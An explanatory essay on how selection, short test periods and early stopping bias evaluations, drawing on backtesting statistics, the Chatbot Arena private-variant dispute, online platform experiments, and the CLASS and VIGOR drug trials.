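Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The calculation uses the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (SR), the number of periods (T), the skewness of its returns (g₃, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution) and their kurtosis (g₄, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common). It also uses the number of trials (N) and the variance of the Sharpe ratios across them (V).

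Suppose the best of 45 strategies has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.10 over 1,250 trading days, or about 1.6 a year. If the strategies' ratios differ only through noise, V is about 1/1,249 and the hurdle is 0.063 a day. With normal returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, below the usual standard of 0.95. Setting the hurdle to zero, which ignores the other 44 trials, would give 0.9998. The shape of the return distribution matters much less here, since a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower the result only from 0.90 to 0.89.

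A value of 0.90 doesn't mean that the strategy has a 90% chance of being good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of misreading among the field's common errors. The 0.95 standard is stricter than a 5% test because the hurdle already includes the average luck of the best trial, and the winner has to clear it by another 1.64 standard errors. The best of 45 independent, worthless strategies would do so only about 0.2% of the time.

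In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, the researchers had logged 545 trials when they evaluated their main strategies on only 139 days of test data. The hurdle was 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year, far above the ratio of any strategy they tested. By the end of the study they had logged 1,620 trials, which would raise the hurdle on the same 139 days to only about 0.29 a day. The short test period therefore contributed more to the high hurdle than the number of trials did.

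Halbert White's reality check, from 2000, replaces the formula with resampling. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the best performer is genuinely superior, given every strategy examined. The test uses the returns of all those strategies and of a benchmark, such as buying and holding the market. The researcher first computes each strategy's average gain over the benchmark and notes the highest. The researcher then draws blocks of dates at random, with replacement, to make an artificial history of the same length, using the same dates for every strategy. Next, the researcher subtracts each strategy's actual average gain from its average gain in the artificial history, so that every strategy has a true gain of zero, and notes the highest result. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial histories whose highest result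 is at least as large as the highest actual gain.

All the strategies are resampled on the same dates, so similar strategies stay similar in each resample, and there is no need to estimate how many of the trials are independent. However, the test treats even terrible strategies as if their true gain were zero, so including many poor, erratic strategies makes it harder for a good one to pass. Peter Hansen's 2005 version, the test of superior predictive ability, changes this step and so detects real differences more often.

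### Uncounted trials and missing conditions

All these methods depend on a record of what the researcher tried, and published backtests rarely include one. If someone ran 1,000 independent trials and reports only 10, the hurdle falls from 3.26 standard errors to 1.57. Bailey and colleagues compare leaving failed trials out of their method to removing patients from a drug trial after learning that the drug did not help them. Adding hopeless strategies also biases the result, because it lowers the median that the selected strategy has to beat.

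*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) uses a language model to search for trading strategies, and its software logs every distinct strategy it evaluates, including each intermediate refinement. The log supplies the number of trials (N) and the variance of their Sharpe ratios (V) for the deflated Sharpe ratio. For their own method, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each guided search. A researcher who wants to use both methods therefore needs to keep the full log and mark which entries are final.

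Other automated searches use a fixed threshold. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes one that accepts any candidate with a t-statistic of at least 3, however many it has already tried. A single worthless strategy has about a 0.1% chance of passing, but if the search tries 1,000 independent worthless strategies, there is a 74% chance that at least one passes. Even a complete log covers only one team's trials, and other teams have usually searched the same price history.

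Even a perfect count of the candidates tried would not help with conditions missing from the data. If all 16 blocks come from years of rising house prices, so does every test set, and the probability of backtest overfitting can be close to zero for a mortgage strategy that fails in the first downturn. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The deflated Sharpe ratio and the reality check have the same limit because they use the same history.

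Reshuffling can also hide a change in the data. Suppose the relation between a signal and returns reversed after the eighth of 16 blocks. Of the 12,870 ways to split the blocks in half, only one selects on the eight old blocks and tests on the eight new ones, as an investor would have had to. Nearly all the others mix old and new blocks in both halves. A chronological test is less precise, but it would show the reversal more clearly.

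### Backtests and later results for 888 algorithms

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 trading algorithms created by users of Quantopian, an online platform for writing and testing such algorithms. Each algorithm had at least six months of data from after its creation. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

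Overfitting is only part of the reason the backtests predicted later performance poorly. Over six months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.41, so later performance was very noisy. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even backtests that measured them perfectly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month Sharpe ratios.

They also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. This points more directly to selection and is what the theory predicts, although users may also have run more backtests on ideas that were weak to begin with. The Sharpe ratio of a backtest, which people usually select on, contained little information about later performance. Some other features were more informative, including the volatility of returns and the largest fall from a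 peak. A machine-learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms it had not seen.

### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

AI companies face a similar choice when they have several versions of a new model to pick from. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models using votes from visitors, who see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there without publishing most of the scores. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

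The size of the score gain from this practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. In its own simulation, the gain was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

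Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. If the variants differ in quality, picking the highest score tends to find a better model, and the gain from better quality lasts. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, treats this as a legitimate use of a benchmark and counts only the gain due to luck as inflation. That is the right way to measure statistical bias, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison is fair to a company that submits one model, or whether visitors' votes are a good proxy for usefulness.

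Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, and chance could explain the gap. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit this noise. At the same precision, the best score among 27 identical copies would average about 22 points above their true score. The operators' figure for this gain, 11 points, implies a standard error of about 5, as expected if each variant had received roughly five times as many votes.

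In a second test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it may be a real difference in how much visitors liked the answers.

Arena first defended its policy by pointing out that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still release whichever variant scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

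A leaderboard has one advantage over a backtest, because new votes keep arriving after release. If luck adds 11 points to a winner's score over its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will bring the expected excess down to 5.5 points, and a score based only on the new votes would have no expected excess. Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. If every score were published, outsiders could see how many variants a company had tried and how widely their scores varied, which are the two facts about a search needed to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio.

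## Test periods too short for delayed effects

More data can average out luck, but it can't reveal an effect that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a video site starts to recommend more sensational videos and tracks how active its users are. Activity rises by 0.4 units at once. Users also slowly tire of the site, and this loss grows towards 1.0, covering half of the remaining distance every 30 days. After t days, the net effect is

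0.4 − (1 − 2^(−t/30))

| Day | Effect on that day | Average effect since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.25 | +0.32 |
| 14 | +0.12 | +0.25 |
| 30 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| 63 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| 180 | −0.58 | −0.36 |

On day 7 the loss is only 0.15, so the change looks good. The net effect turns negative after about day 22 and ends up at −0.6. An analyst who reports the average over the whole test will notice the negative effect even later, because that average stays positive until about day 49.

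The 30-day half-life is realistic. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. The participants said that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. But a survey of 13 organisations cited in the paper found that most experiments run for two weeks or less.

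An analyst could plot the effect by day and see it fall from 0.40 to 0.25 within the week, but an effect that stays positive could decline in the same way. If users lose interest in a novelty, the effect might start at 0.40 and settle at 0.20, with the temporary part halving every 3.5 days. It would also be 0.25 on day 7, and it would stay within about 0.02 of the first curve all week. Pinterest saw this harmless kind of decline when it tested badges. The increase in daily users shrank from 7% soon after the start to 2.5% in the long run.

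### The arrhythmia trial and the surrogate paradox

In medicine, a surrogate is an early outcome that researchers use to predict a treatment's effect on a later one. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. Drugs could suppress these beats, and a portable monitor could confirm that they had done so long before anyone knew whether the patients lived longer.

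The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the researchers first looked for a drug that worked on each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients and randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers then stopped giving these two drugs. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo.

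A one-month trial of the same size would probably have missed the harm. Assuming constant death rates, about six patients on the drugs and two on placebo would have died. Even if the drugs made no difference, at least six of eight deaths would occur in the drug group 14% of the time by chance.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice published a formal condition for surrogates in the same year. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome. Prentice's surrogacy condition is

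P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The requirement is that, once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the final outcome. This is much stronger than requiring the surrogate and the outcome to be correlated. Extra heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but the drugs also changed the risk of death in a way the beat count didn't capture.

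If the effects simply add up, the total effect of a treatment is

(effect on S) × (effect of S on Y) + (effect on Y by other routes)

The drugs raised mortality by 4.6 percentage points. If suppressing the extra beats saved one patient in a hundred, the drugs must have killed 5.6 in a hundred in other ways. The extra beats may instead have been only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them saved nobody.

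A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate and better surrogate values go with better final outcomes, but the treatment makes the final outcome worse. Strict definitions also require that the surrogate itself affects the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any case in which a short-term surrogate gives the wrong sign for the long-run effect.

*Preliminary report* left open whether the trial's result applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticises doctors for applying the result to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

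### What a surrogate index assumes

A single early measure is unlikely to capture everything that a treatment does. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues therefore proposed the surrogate index, which combines several. The analyst fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measures, using past data that contain both, and then applies it to each participant's early measures in a new randomised experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

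Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, set out the two assumptions that the method needs. With S now standing for all the early measures together, they are

- surrogacy: P(Y | S, treated) = P(Y | S, untreated)
- comparability: P(Y | S, past data) = P(Y | S, new experiment)

Surrogacy rules out a concept shift caused by the treatment, and comparability rules out a concept shift between the past data and the experiment.

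The video site's change breaks surrogacy. Suppose that in the past, users who were one unit more active in a given week were also one unit more active six months later. The index would then predict a long-run gain of 0.32 from the first week's average gain of 0.32, but the actual effect after six months is −0.58. Two users who were equally active in the first week will differ in later activity if only one keeps getting sensational recommendations. Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a service has this problem, because it continues to affect users after the test.

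Past data can also mislead when something else drives both short-term and long-term activity. People with a lot of free time are active this week and will probably be active in six months. A model fitted to their behaviour will attribute the effect of free time to this week's activity. If a redesigned button raises this week's activity, the model will overestimate the button's effect in six months, because the button doesn't give people more free time.

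Hartog and colleagues tested both assumptions together on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. If the assumptions hold and the relations are linear, the equation that links early to late outcomes among untreated users should also link early to late treatment effects. They rejected this prediction (p = 0.00002). The test can't show which assumption failed, and a nonlinear relation could also produce this result.

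### Reversals and slow growth on online platforms

Several platforms have seen effects change sign. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) describes a random group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality filters. Removing the filters against clickbait and "ad farms" made the most difference. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. The paper takes the one-month result from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and it doesn't give the size of the eventual loss.

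YouTube made the opposite change and lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. This account also comes from a book, which quotes YouTube's Cristos Goodrow.

Sigerson and colleagues add two more cases. When Facebook began sending users only the notifications that seemed relevant to them, users spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results, and those users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that counted searches as a sign of success could have judged the worse version to be better.

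All four cases involve the quality or relevance of what users see. A plausible explanation is that people react to a headline or notification immediately but need many visits to learn whether a site is worth their time. The workshop participants said reversals are also more common in games that push players hard to spend money and in some price tests.

Other effects keep their sign but take a long time to reach full size. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied the number of adverts that nearly 35 million listeners heard on Pandora, an internet radio service, for 21 months. The group with the most adverts heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest. A 1% increase in adverts reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month or so, and by 0.07% by the end. The effect grew for a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months.

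A threefold error like this matters for only some decisions. If Pandora played 10% more adverts per hour, the early estimate implies that listeners would hear 9.8% more adverts in total, and the late estimate implies 9.2%. Someone who cares only about the number of adverts heard would make the same choice either way, but someone who used the early estimate to predict how many listeners Pandora will lose would be badly wrong.

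How long an effect takes to stabilise also depends on the metric. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

Pandora could not have solved its problem with past records alone. Goli and colleagues also applied several standard methods to the ordinary variation in adverts between listeners. The resulting estimates suggested that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed an increase.

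### How often a short test gives the wrong decision

Most workshop participants did not consider reversals a common problem. They thought published accounts exaggerate them, because a reversal makes a better story than an effect that stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Microsoft researchers, who could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

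In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) report a similar experience at Google. They built a proxy for the number of daily users from 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, then checked it on more than 500 later ones. The proxy never showed a significant effect in the opposite direction to the long-term result. In other analyses this did happen, but in under 1% of experiments. However, their long-term result was the average over the last seven days of a 30-day test, so it could not show a reversal that takes three months.

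The proxy was also more sensitive, an advantage unrelated to delay. It detected 72% of the significant long-term effects on daily users, while the early count of daily users detected about 40%. A company that didn't use proxies would therefore miss many real improvements.

The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared decisions based on 14 days of data with decisions based on 63 days, across 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. A simple surrogate index predicted the 63-day average of a measure from its first 14 daily values. The index led to the same statistical conclusions as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time. In none of these tests would relying on it have led Netflix to launch a variant that was significantly harmful over the full period.

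Zhang and colleagues also compare the variants selected using the index with those that would be launched under a simple rule, which is to launch every variant whose 63-day effect is positive and significant. They report a precision of 79%, the share of variants selected using the index that would also be launched under the rule, and a recall of 65%, the share of launches under the rule that are also selected using the index. The comparison does not use Netflix's actual launch decisions.

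These figures are consistent with 95% agreement because most variants are not winners. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants pass the 63-day rule. With a recall of 65%, the index identifies 65 of them and misses 35. With a precision of 79%, it selects 82 variants, including 17 that fail the rule. The two methods therefore disagree on 35 + 17 = 52 variants, or about 5%. Rejecting every variant would already give 90% agreement in this example, so 95% is less impressive than it sounds.

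The errors are also less serious than a recall of 65% might suggest. The 63-day results are noisy too, so some of the missed winners probably passed the longer test by luck. Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are worthwhile even at this recall, because Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed winners, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This argument assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones and require few resources to test.

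The comparison makes short tests look somewhat better than they are, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. In the video example, the average effect over 63 days is −0.07, but the effect on day 63 is −0.37. A noisy test could easily miss the average effect.

The Netflix result is consistent with the Facebook and YouTube cases, because YouTube reported its recovery at three months and Facebook's loss was visible after two years, both beyond the 63 days. Low reversal rates are good evidence about ordinary algorithm changes over a month or two. A team that works on clickbait filters should expect a higher rate, and the overall average is of little use for estimating its own risk. The size of each reversal also matters. If one launch in a hundred reverses, the company still gains overall unless that launch loses more than the other 99 gain.

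Nobody knows the overall rate for longer periods. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive and companies reserve them for their most important changes. Teams also tend to stop an experiment early when its effect is very large in either direction, so the experiments that run long are not typical.

### Holdbacks, learned surrogates and refitting

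The most direct remedy is to keep measuring after launch. In a holdback, a random group of users stays on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* reports that Spotify often releases a change to 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on the old version for several weeks to measure, for example, how many users remain after six weeks. A six-week holdback would have revealed the video site's mistake, since the effect there is −0.22 on day 42, but it would have been far too short to show the full effect of Pandora's adverts.

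A holdback denies some users an improvement if the change is good, and engineers have to keep the old version running. The small holdback group also makes the estimate less precise. With a 90/10 split, the standard error is two-thirds larger than with an even split of the same users.

Some companies use a cumulative holdback, in which one group receives none of the changes launched over a period such as six or twelve months. Zito and colleagues call this the best tool they have found for checking a proxy, because it shows whether the combined effect of the launches the proxy supported was to improve the goal. But it can't easily show the effect of each launch. If nine launches each raise the goal by 0.1 and a tenth lowers it by 0.6, the total is still +0.3, so the harmful launch stays in place.

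Holdbacks can also miss effects that spread beyond the users in the test. If a new ranking leads people to make more sensational videos, users in the holdback will see those videos too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that long experiments with chronological feeds measured the effect on viewers but not on people who post. Short tests also include few of the people who rarely visit, and those people may respond differently.

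Once a holdback provides a direct but noisy estimate of the goal, the company has to decide how much weight to give that estimate relative to the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives weights that shift towards the goal as the experiment grows and towards the proxy as the proxy improves. Chou developed them for goals that are noisy rather than delayed, so they apply only once the holdback has run long enough to estimate the goal directly.

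A company that has run many long experiments can use them to learn how early effects develop. Hartog and colleagues take a new experiment's daily effects up to day 19, find past experiments whose effects followed a similar path, and use those to predict the effect on day 55. Their method doesn't require the treatment to work only through the early measures. They fitted it on earlier DoorDash experiments and tested it on the next 50. It was more accurate than methods that predict the treated and untreated groups' outcomes and take the difference. They had no data on individual users, so they could not compare the method with the standard surrogate index.

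This approach needs at least as many long experiments as the model has early measures, and usually many more. The past experiments must also resemble the new one. Workshop participants warned that a surrogate learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for a test of ranking. Because companies stop obviously bad changes early, the past experiments also contain few examples of harm.

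Regressing late effects on early ones also gives a biased answer. If the treated group contains more enthusiastic users by chance, both its early and late results will be too high. Suppose the true early and late effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1 across experiments, while the errors in measuring them each have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5. The regression slope will then be (0.5 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.4, although the true slope is zero. Analysts can remove this false relation by splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. This makes the errors independent, but each estimate comes from half as many users. Noise in the early effects still biases any real slope towards zero, which analysts can correct if they know how large the noise is.

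Even a good surrogate can become outdated as the product and its users change. Zito and colleagues refit theirs every five to six months and test it on experiments not used in the fit. Each refit needs recent experiments with known long-term results, so the team has to keep running long-term experiments. The new weights also make it harder to compare results from before and after the refit.

Refitting works best when the long-term result arrives quickly compared with the pace of change. Google's proxy predicts an outcome at 30 days, so a refit can use experiments that started last month. If a proxy predicts users' activity after two years, the company can refit it only with experiments that started at least two years ago, however often it does so.

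## Stopping, extending or reusing a test period after seeing results

Suppose a trading strategy gains or loses 1% each month with equal probability, so it is worthless. An analyst who wants to report its average monthly return stops after one month if that month was good, and otherwise continues for a second month. Half the time, the report shows +1%. A quarter of the time it shows the average of a loss and a gain, which is 0, and a quarter of the time it shows −1%. The average report is

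½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25%

The estimate is biased, even though the analyst has left out no data, because a good first month counts in full while a bad one is averaged with a second month. The strategy's total profit still averages zero, because no stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable. The bias comes from giving a one-month test as much weight as a two-month test.

### Repeated looks at accumulating data

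Significance tests have the same problem. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often a treatment with no effect produces a significant result if researchers test at the 5% level at regular intervals and stop at the first significant result. The rate is 8% with two tests, as when a researcher fails to find an effect, doubles the sample and tests again. It rises to 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty.

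Ten independent tests would give a false positive 40% of the time. Ten looks at the same growing data set do so less often because they share observations, but the rate keeps rising towards 100%. To see why, take a test statistic Z that is still between −1.96 and 1.96, and wait until there are 100 times as much data. The new value is

Z_new = 0.1 × Z_old + 0.995 × Z_fresh

where Z_fresh comes only from the data collected since the last look. The old data now hardly matter, so the new value falls outside ±1.96 with a probability of at least 4.9%, whatever happened before. After k such looks, the chance of never having seen a significant result is at most 0.951 to the power k, which tends to zero. A researcher with unlimited time and data is therefore certain to find an effect eventually, although the wait may be extremely long.

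On a website, software can repeat the significance test after every visitor. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives an example in which this raises the false positive rate from 5% to 26.1%. It also mentions an A/B testing framework that supplies code to stop experiments automatically at the first significant result.

### CLASS and the first six months

A researcher can also let a test finish and then report only part of it. Ibuprofen and similar painkillers can cause stomach ulcers, and drug companies developed COX-2 inhibitors to try to relieve pain with less damage. The Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) compared one of these, celecoxib, with ibuprofen and diclofenac. It ran from September 1998 to March 2000, and 7,968 patients took at least one dose. The published report, *Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib* (2000), covered six months of treatment.

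After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released the full data, Therapeutics Initiative's *COX-2 inhibitors update* (2002) pointed out that CLASS was two trials, lasting up to 15 and 12 months. The main outcome in both protocols was ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction). *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe, 2002) adds that the FDA was worried about long-term use, because COX-2 helps ulcers heal and blocking it might cause more complications over time.

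The table gives the number of patients with each outcome, leaving out a few events that the trials' rules excluded from the main analysis.

| Outcome and period | Celecoxib (3,987 patients) | Ibuprofen or diclofenac (3,981 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer complications, six months | 11 | 20 | 0.09 |
| Ulcer complications, whole study | 17 | 21 | 0.45 |
| Complications or symptomatic ulcers, six months | 30 | 49 | 0.02 |
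| Complications or symptomatic ulcers, whole study | 43 | 62 | 0.04 |

The shorter, six-month period made celecoxib look much better on the main outcome, with 45% fewer complications instead of 19% fewer, but the difference was still not significant. The published claim of a benefit relied on adding symptomatic ulcers to the outcome. The difference in that combined outcome was significant over both periods, so the claim depended more on the change of outcome than on the change of period.

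G.D. Searle defended the six-month analysis in its *CLASS Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2001). Many high-risk patients had left the study during the first six months, and more patients on diclofenac than on celecoxib had left because of stomach trouble. Searle argued that comparing the patients who remained would be misleading. Jüni and colleagues replied that withdrawals had risen gradually, with no jump after six months, and at similar rates in all groups. They also objected that the paper did not mention the full results, which were available when it was submitted.

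The counts partly support the company. At the rate of the first six months, patients on the older drugs should have had about 12 more complications afterwards. They had one, which is very unlikely to be chance, but celecoxib's rate barely changed. Either the older drugs had caused the patients most at risk to drop out, or celecoxib carried a late risk of the kind that worried the FDA. The data can't show which explanation is right, and readers of the six-month report couldn't tell from it that the question existed.

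When the trials ended also depended on results, but this was less harmful because a rule based on the total number of events does not in itself favour either drug. G.D. Searle had planned to continue until each trial had 20 complications or the two together had 45. By 24 November 1999 there were 36, new cases had almost ceased, and the oversight committees recommended stopping.

### VIGOR and its two cut-off dates

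Merck's VIGOR trial compared another COX-2 inhibitor, rofecoxib (Vioxx), with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients taking rofecoxib had about half as many stomach events as those taking naproxen. The trial report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 23 November 2000, counted stomach events up to a later date than heart attacks, so it measured the benefit over a longer period than the harm.

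Three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib, fell between the two dates. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, published the figures with and without them:

| Heart attacks counted | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the earlier date | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Including the three later ones | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

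Merck said in its defence that the three events came "after the pre-specified cut-off date", as quoted in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that an independent safety board had set the cut-off date for heart events, about two weeks earlier than the one for stomach events, without telling the investigators. He argued that researchers must not change such rules later, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same.

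The journal's editors disputed this history in 2006. They put the gap at a month and said that Merck had chosen the earlier date shortly before the trial ended. Their exposure figures are also hard to reconcile with a two-week gap. The longer count adds 383 person-years on rofecoxib, whereas two more weeks for about 4,000 patients would add at most 155. There was also time to update the paper before publication. A memo shows that at least two authors knew of the three heart attacks four and a half months before it was published, and a timeline in CMAJ shows that Merck reported them to the FDA on 2 August 2000.

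Schnitzer is right that the three events hardly changed the overall risk, but they mattered more for patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin. Including the events raised the relative risk in that group from 2.25 to 3.00, though neither figure is statistically significant on its own. Curfman and colleagues say that leaving the events out led to a misleading contrast with patients who did need aspirin.

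The article's presentation of the heart attacks probably misled more readers than the cut-off did. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) notes that the article reported the risk with naproxen as 0.2 times the risk with rofecoxib, and suggested without evidence that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after finding that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. Stomach events were a poor proxy for overall safety. In VIGOR, rofecoxib reduced complicated ulcers by 0.5 percentage points, but Therapeutics Initiative calculated that other serious adverse events rose by 1.9 points.

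### Trials stopped early for benefit

Researchers sometimes end a trial because the treatment already seems to work. According to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, they do this mainly for ethical reasons, since continuing would deny the control group the better treatment and delay it for everyone else. However, such a trial is likely to stop at what *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls a "random high".

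*The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a review by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials stopped early for benefit. On average, the trials had recruited 63% of the planned patients, and half had recorded 66 or fewer outcome events. The median reduction in risk was 47%, which is implausibly large for most treatments, and trials with fewer events reported larger effects. But trials of very effective treatments also stop early and record few events, so this pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

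In a more direct comparison, Bassler and colleagues (2010) matched 91 trials stopped early with 424 completed trials that addressed the same questions. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the completed ones. For example, if completed trials found a relative risk of 0.80, stopped trials would have found about 0.57.

This comparison overstates the bias, because completed trials underestimate the effect on average. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 1 unit, which gives a complete trial an 80% chance of a significant result. The researchers look once, halfway through, and stop if Z exceeds 2.80. About 21% of trials stop, and these report an average effect of 1.70. The rest had weaker first-half results on average, and they report an average effect of 0.91. Weighting every trial by its number of patients gives an average of exactly 1, for the same reason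 that the trading strategy's total profit averaged zero.

Schou and Marschner made this argument in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping* (2013). A meta-analysis that leaves out trials that stopped early will underestimate the effect, while one that includes all of them has little bias. This answers the objection for someone who combines many trials, but not for a doctor who reads only one that stopped early, and 92 of the 143 such trials in Montori's review appeared in high-impact journals.

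The size of the exaggeration also depends on how often treatments have large effects. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, assuming that only 1% of drugs work as well as warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The rarer such drugs are, the more likely it is that a very strong early result is due to luck.

Stopping early shortens the evaluation period, which can hide delayed harm. In the VIGOR trial, according to Berman, the rate of heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib rose most sharply after about eight months.

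### Reusing a holdout

Machine-learning developers can peek at a holdout in much the same way, except that between looks they adjust the model in response to its score instead of adding data. Any resulting gain on the holdout that doesn't carry over to new data is called adaptive overfitting.

Reusing a holdout can inflate a score far more than picking the best of many fixed candidates does. Suppose a holdout has 10,000 yes-or-no labels and an analyst submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set scores about 51.6%. The analyst can do better by reversing every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 1,000 on each label. The combined answer scores about 60% on the holdout because each set's score gives a little information about the labels, and the vote combines that information. It would still score 50% on new cases.

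Choosing a checkpoint is a common and milder form of reuse. During training, developers save copies of the model (checkpoints), score each on the same validation set and keep the best. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70% and the validation set has 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of 1.45 points. If the errors were independent, the best score would be 2.7 points too high on average. But neighbouring checkpoints mostly give the same answers, and if the correlation between scores is 0.9, the excess is only about 0.9 points. Choosing a checkpoint this way is reasonable if the developers report accuracy on other data. The excess grows if they also use the validation set to choose the architecture, training data and learning rate.

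### What happened when researchers built new test sets

Many teams had reused the public image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, which in theory could have inflated their scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new ImageNet test set, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But their ranking barely changed, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If the later models' gains had come from reuse of the old test set, those gains should have shrunk on the new one.

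The new images seem to have been harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the ratings that Recht and colleagues had used to match the new images to the old ones in difficulty. Correcting for this noise left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

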